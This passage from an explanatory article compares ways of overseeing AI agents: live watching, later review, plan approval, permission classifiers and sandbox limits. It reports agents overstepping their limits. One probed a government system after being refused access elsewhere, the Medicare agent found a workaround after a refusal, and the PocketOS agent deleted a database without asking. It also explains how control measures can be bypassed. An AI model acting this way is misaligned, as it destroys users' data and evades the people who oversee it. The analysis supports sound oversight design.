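| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

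TechRadar reports an 84-day delay before the notice, apparently because it counts from the date of the access in US time to the date of the email in Australian time.

Later review accounts for 54 of the 83 days. During the other 29, OpenAI knew about the access but hadn't told Services Australia, so better logs or replay would not have shortened that period. OpenAI then emailed a public inbox for security tips, where the message waited almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office heard of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

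Rejecting the agent's medical spending report in August would not have undone what the agent did in June. During the delay, the agency also couldn't repair a hole it didn't know about, and somebody else could have found it.

People could not realistically have watched every session live. According to Information Age, OpenAI found the incident in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and only software could have watched that many. There would have been a warning sign for it to detect well before the agent got in, because probing one government body after being refused access by another is odd behavior.

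### Can people keep watching?

A person could in principle watch every session if there were only a handful. The best evidence of what users do comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which people mostly use interactively. By default, it asks for approval before each action, but users can set it to approve every action automatically.

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

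Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the work, interrupting when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the rise in interruptions is evidence that they are still paying attention. But as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users missed. If 20 per cent of turns needed an interruption and users interrupted 9 per cent, they would have missed more than half of the turns that needed one.

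Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. In ordinary work, live watching is therefore probably valuable mostly because it saves time. A user who sees after five minutes that the agent has misread the request doesn't have to wait another half hour for a useless result.

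These turns were also short, with a median of about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Watching for 45 seconds is easy, and people may not keep the habits they form during such short turns when a background session runs for an hour.

The participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study are a closer match because they could step in while several tasks ran. Half of those whose agent guessed a ticket price didn't notice the guess, even though they knew researchers were studying them. Someone watching many sessions on a second screen shortly before a meeting is unlikely to do better.

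The products encourage people to run more sessions than they can follow. Jules ran each task on its own machine with its own log, and users had to open a task to see its progress or approve its plan. Copilot sends notices in the JetBrains and Eclipse editors when a job starts and finishes, but these don't help users catch a problem in between. The /swarm feature in Google's Antigravity has a message board, a list of agents and a graph of their steps. According to Google, as of December 2026 a user can inspect and steer any agent from there. This is better than opening eight separate logs, but one person can still follow only so much at once.

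A live watcher also has less information than a later reviewer. In the earlier example, the agent edited the wrong file, noticed the mistake, and undid the edit. Someone watching might have stopped the session at the first edit and gained nothing. A later reviewer knows the outcome and can go straight to the steps that affected it.

### When does watching pay for itself?

A simple model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from any study. Suppose a session takes 40 minutes to watch and 5 minutes to review afterwards, so later review saves 35 minutes. The other quantities are:

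- p, the chance that the session contains a harmful error
- L, what the error costs if nobody catches it, in minutes of work
- w, the share of harmful errors that a live watcher catches in time
- r, the share that a later reviewer catches
- s, the share of the harm that is already done, and beyond repair, when the later review takes place

With live watching, the expected loss is p × L × (1 − w). A later reviewer catches a share r of the errors but can prevent only the part of the harm that hasn't happened yet, so the expected loss is p × L × [1 − (1 − s) × r]. Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage of watching. Later review costs less overall when

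time saved > p × L × [w − (1 − s) × r]

Suppose 1 session in 20 contains a harmful error (p = 0.05), the watcher catches 60 per cent of these errors (w = 0.6) and the later reviewer catches half (r = 0.5). The table gives the break-even value of L, below which later review is cheaper. The last column assumes a distracted watcher who catches only 30 per cent.

| Share of harm done before review (s) | Break-even L, attentive watcher | Break-even L, distracted watcher |
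|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 hours | None; later review is always cheaper |
| 0.5 | 33 hours | 233 hours |
| 0.9 | 21 hours | 47 hours |

For the rounding fix without the emails, s is close to zero, because the shop doesn't use the code until somebody merges it. Watching would be worth the time only if the error caused at least about three weeks of work for somebody, and a wrong cent on some discounted prices probably wouldn't. If most of the harm happens during the session, the threshold drops to 21 hours, which a deleted customer database could easily exceed.

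The case of the distracted watcher matters more than the exact thresholds. When nothing irreversible can happen, someone who half-watches a session catches fewer errors than someone who reviews it later, and spends eight times as long.

A careful team might watch the session and also review it afterwards, in which case watching adds the full 40 minutes to the review time. If the reviewer is as likely to catch the errors the watcher missed as any others, watching is worth the time when L exceeds 44 hours at s = 0, or 23 hours at s = 0.9. So when the harm is reversible, watching is more attractive as an addition to later review than as a replacement. When most of the harm comes early, the choice between the two makes little difference.

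The model treats w as a property of the watcher, which is a weakness in the PocketOS case. The deletion took nine seconds, so w is close to zero however attentive the person is. Neither live watching nor later review would have prevented it, so it is more useful to lower p or s. Making everything irreversible wait until after the review lowers s from 0.9 to 0 and raises the break-even point from 21 hours to 117. Cutting p from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 raises it to 106 hours, even if s stays at 0.9.

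### Approval points and limits

Plan approval requires the user's attention once, before the agent writes any code. It is particularly good for catching misread requests. If the plan for the rounding fix includes "round to steps of five cents" and the user wanted the nearest cent, the user can correct it in a few seconds, before the mistake reaches the code and its tests.

Jules asked the user to approve its plan, but if the user navigated away, a timer eventually approved it, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. That makes sense for an agent marketed as needing no supervision, but a team that treats approval as a safeguard may not realise that a plan can be approved without a response from the user.

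In January 2026, Google added an agent that criticises and refines plans that no person has to approve, before Jules runs any code. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5 per cent reduction in task failure rates. This seems to be a relative reduction. If so, a failure rate of 20 per cent would fall to about 18. That would be worth a small delay, but Google doesn't give the original rate or define a failure.

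However, no plan lists every command. PocketOS's agent decided to delete the volume only after it ran into an unexpected problem, so an approved plan for the original task wouldn't have included the deletion. Permission requests address this by pausing the agent before a risky action.

Their weakness is that people tire of answering them, and in a background session nobody may be there to answer. Cursor's Auto-review mode is meant to reduce their number. A classifier model sorts the agent's actions into acceptable and risky. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often then choose a safer route. Cursor reports that about 7 per cent of chats in this mode lead to at least one interruption of the user, and that some of its business customers previously saw roughly 40 per cent of actions blocked. The two figures aren't comparable because a chat can contain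 dozens of actions, and neither shows how many dangerous actions the classifier let through. Having the agent look for another way is also risky, as shown by the Medicare agent, which found one after it was refused.

Anthropic argues against rules that would make people approve every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this position, but the argument holds for routine steps. A user who has approved 60 harmless commands is unlikely to judge the 61st well. The argument is weaker against requiring approval for the few actions that nobody can undo.

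An agent can also ask for help when no permission rule requires it to, but in a background session a good question is useful only if it reaches the user. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic points out that these questions aren't necessarily the right ones. PocketOS's agent asked nothing before it deleted the volume.

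Alerts can pass the agent's questions to the user and report suspicious events that the agent doesn't ask about. Software could notify the user when a session contacts an unfamiliar domain, spends more than a set amount, or tries a workaround after a refusal. The user then checks one session for a minute instead of watching six for an hour. An alert alone comes too late to stop a nine-second deletion, so the software should also pause the session for the most dangerous actions.

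Limits on the machine work even if nobody is watching. In April 2026, Codex cloud tasks still ran without internet access by default. Vaughan describes three settings for users who turn it on: an empty list to which they add domains, a ready-made list of more than 80 common sources of software, or the whole internet. Users can also restrict the agent to web requests that read information. This restriction would have blocked the command that deleted PocketOS's database, because that command was a POST request, a type meant for sending data to a server. The restriction wouldn't stop every leak, because an agent can put a password into the address of a page it asks to read.

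Codex also removes stored secrets from the environment before the agent starts, but ordinary environment variables stay available throughout the task. A user who saves a database password as an ordinary variable instead of a secret exposes it to the agent. If the agent needs a credential, the credential should give access to only one project. Railway offered such tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that its setup process made the broadest tokens the easiest to create.

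With these limits in place, review before merging can prevent much more harm, because most of the possible harm can't happen until the change is merged. The shop could have its agent write the 40 emails to a file in the pull request, with no access to the mail service. A separate program would send them only after the reviewer has read the diff and a few of the emails and merged the change.
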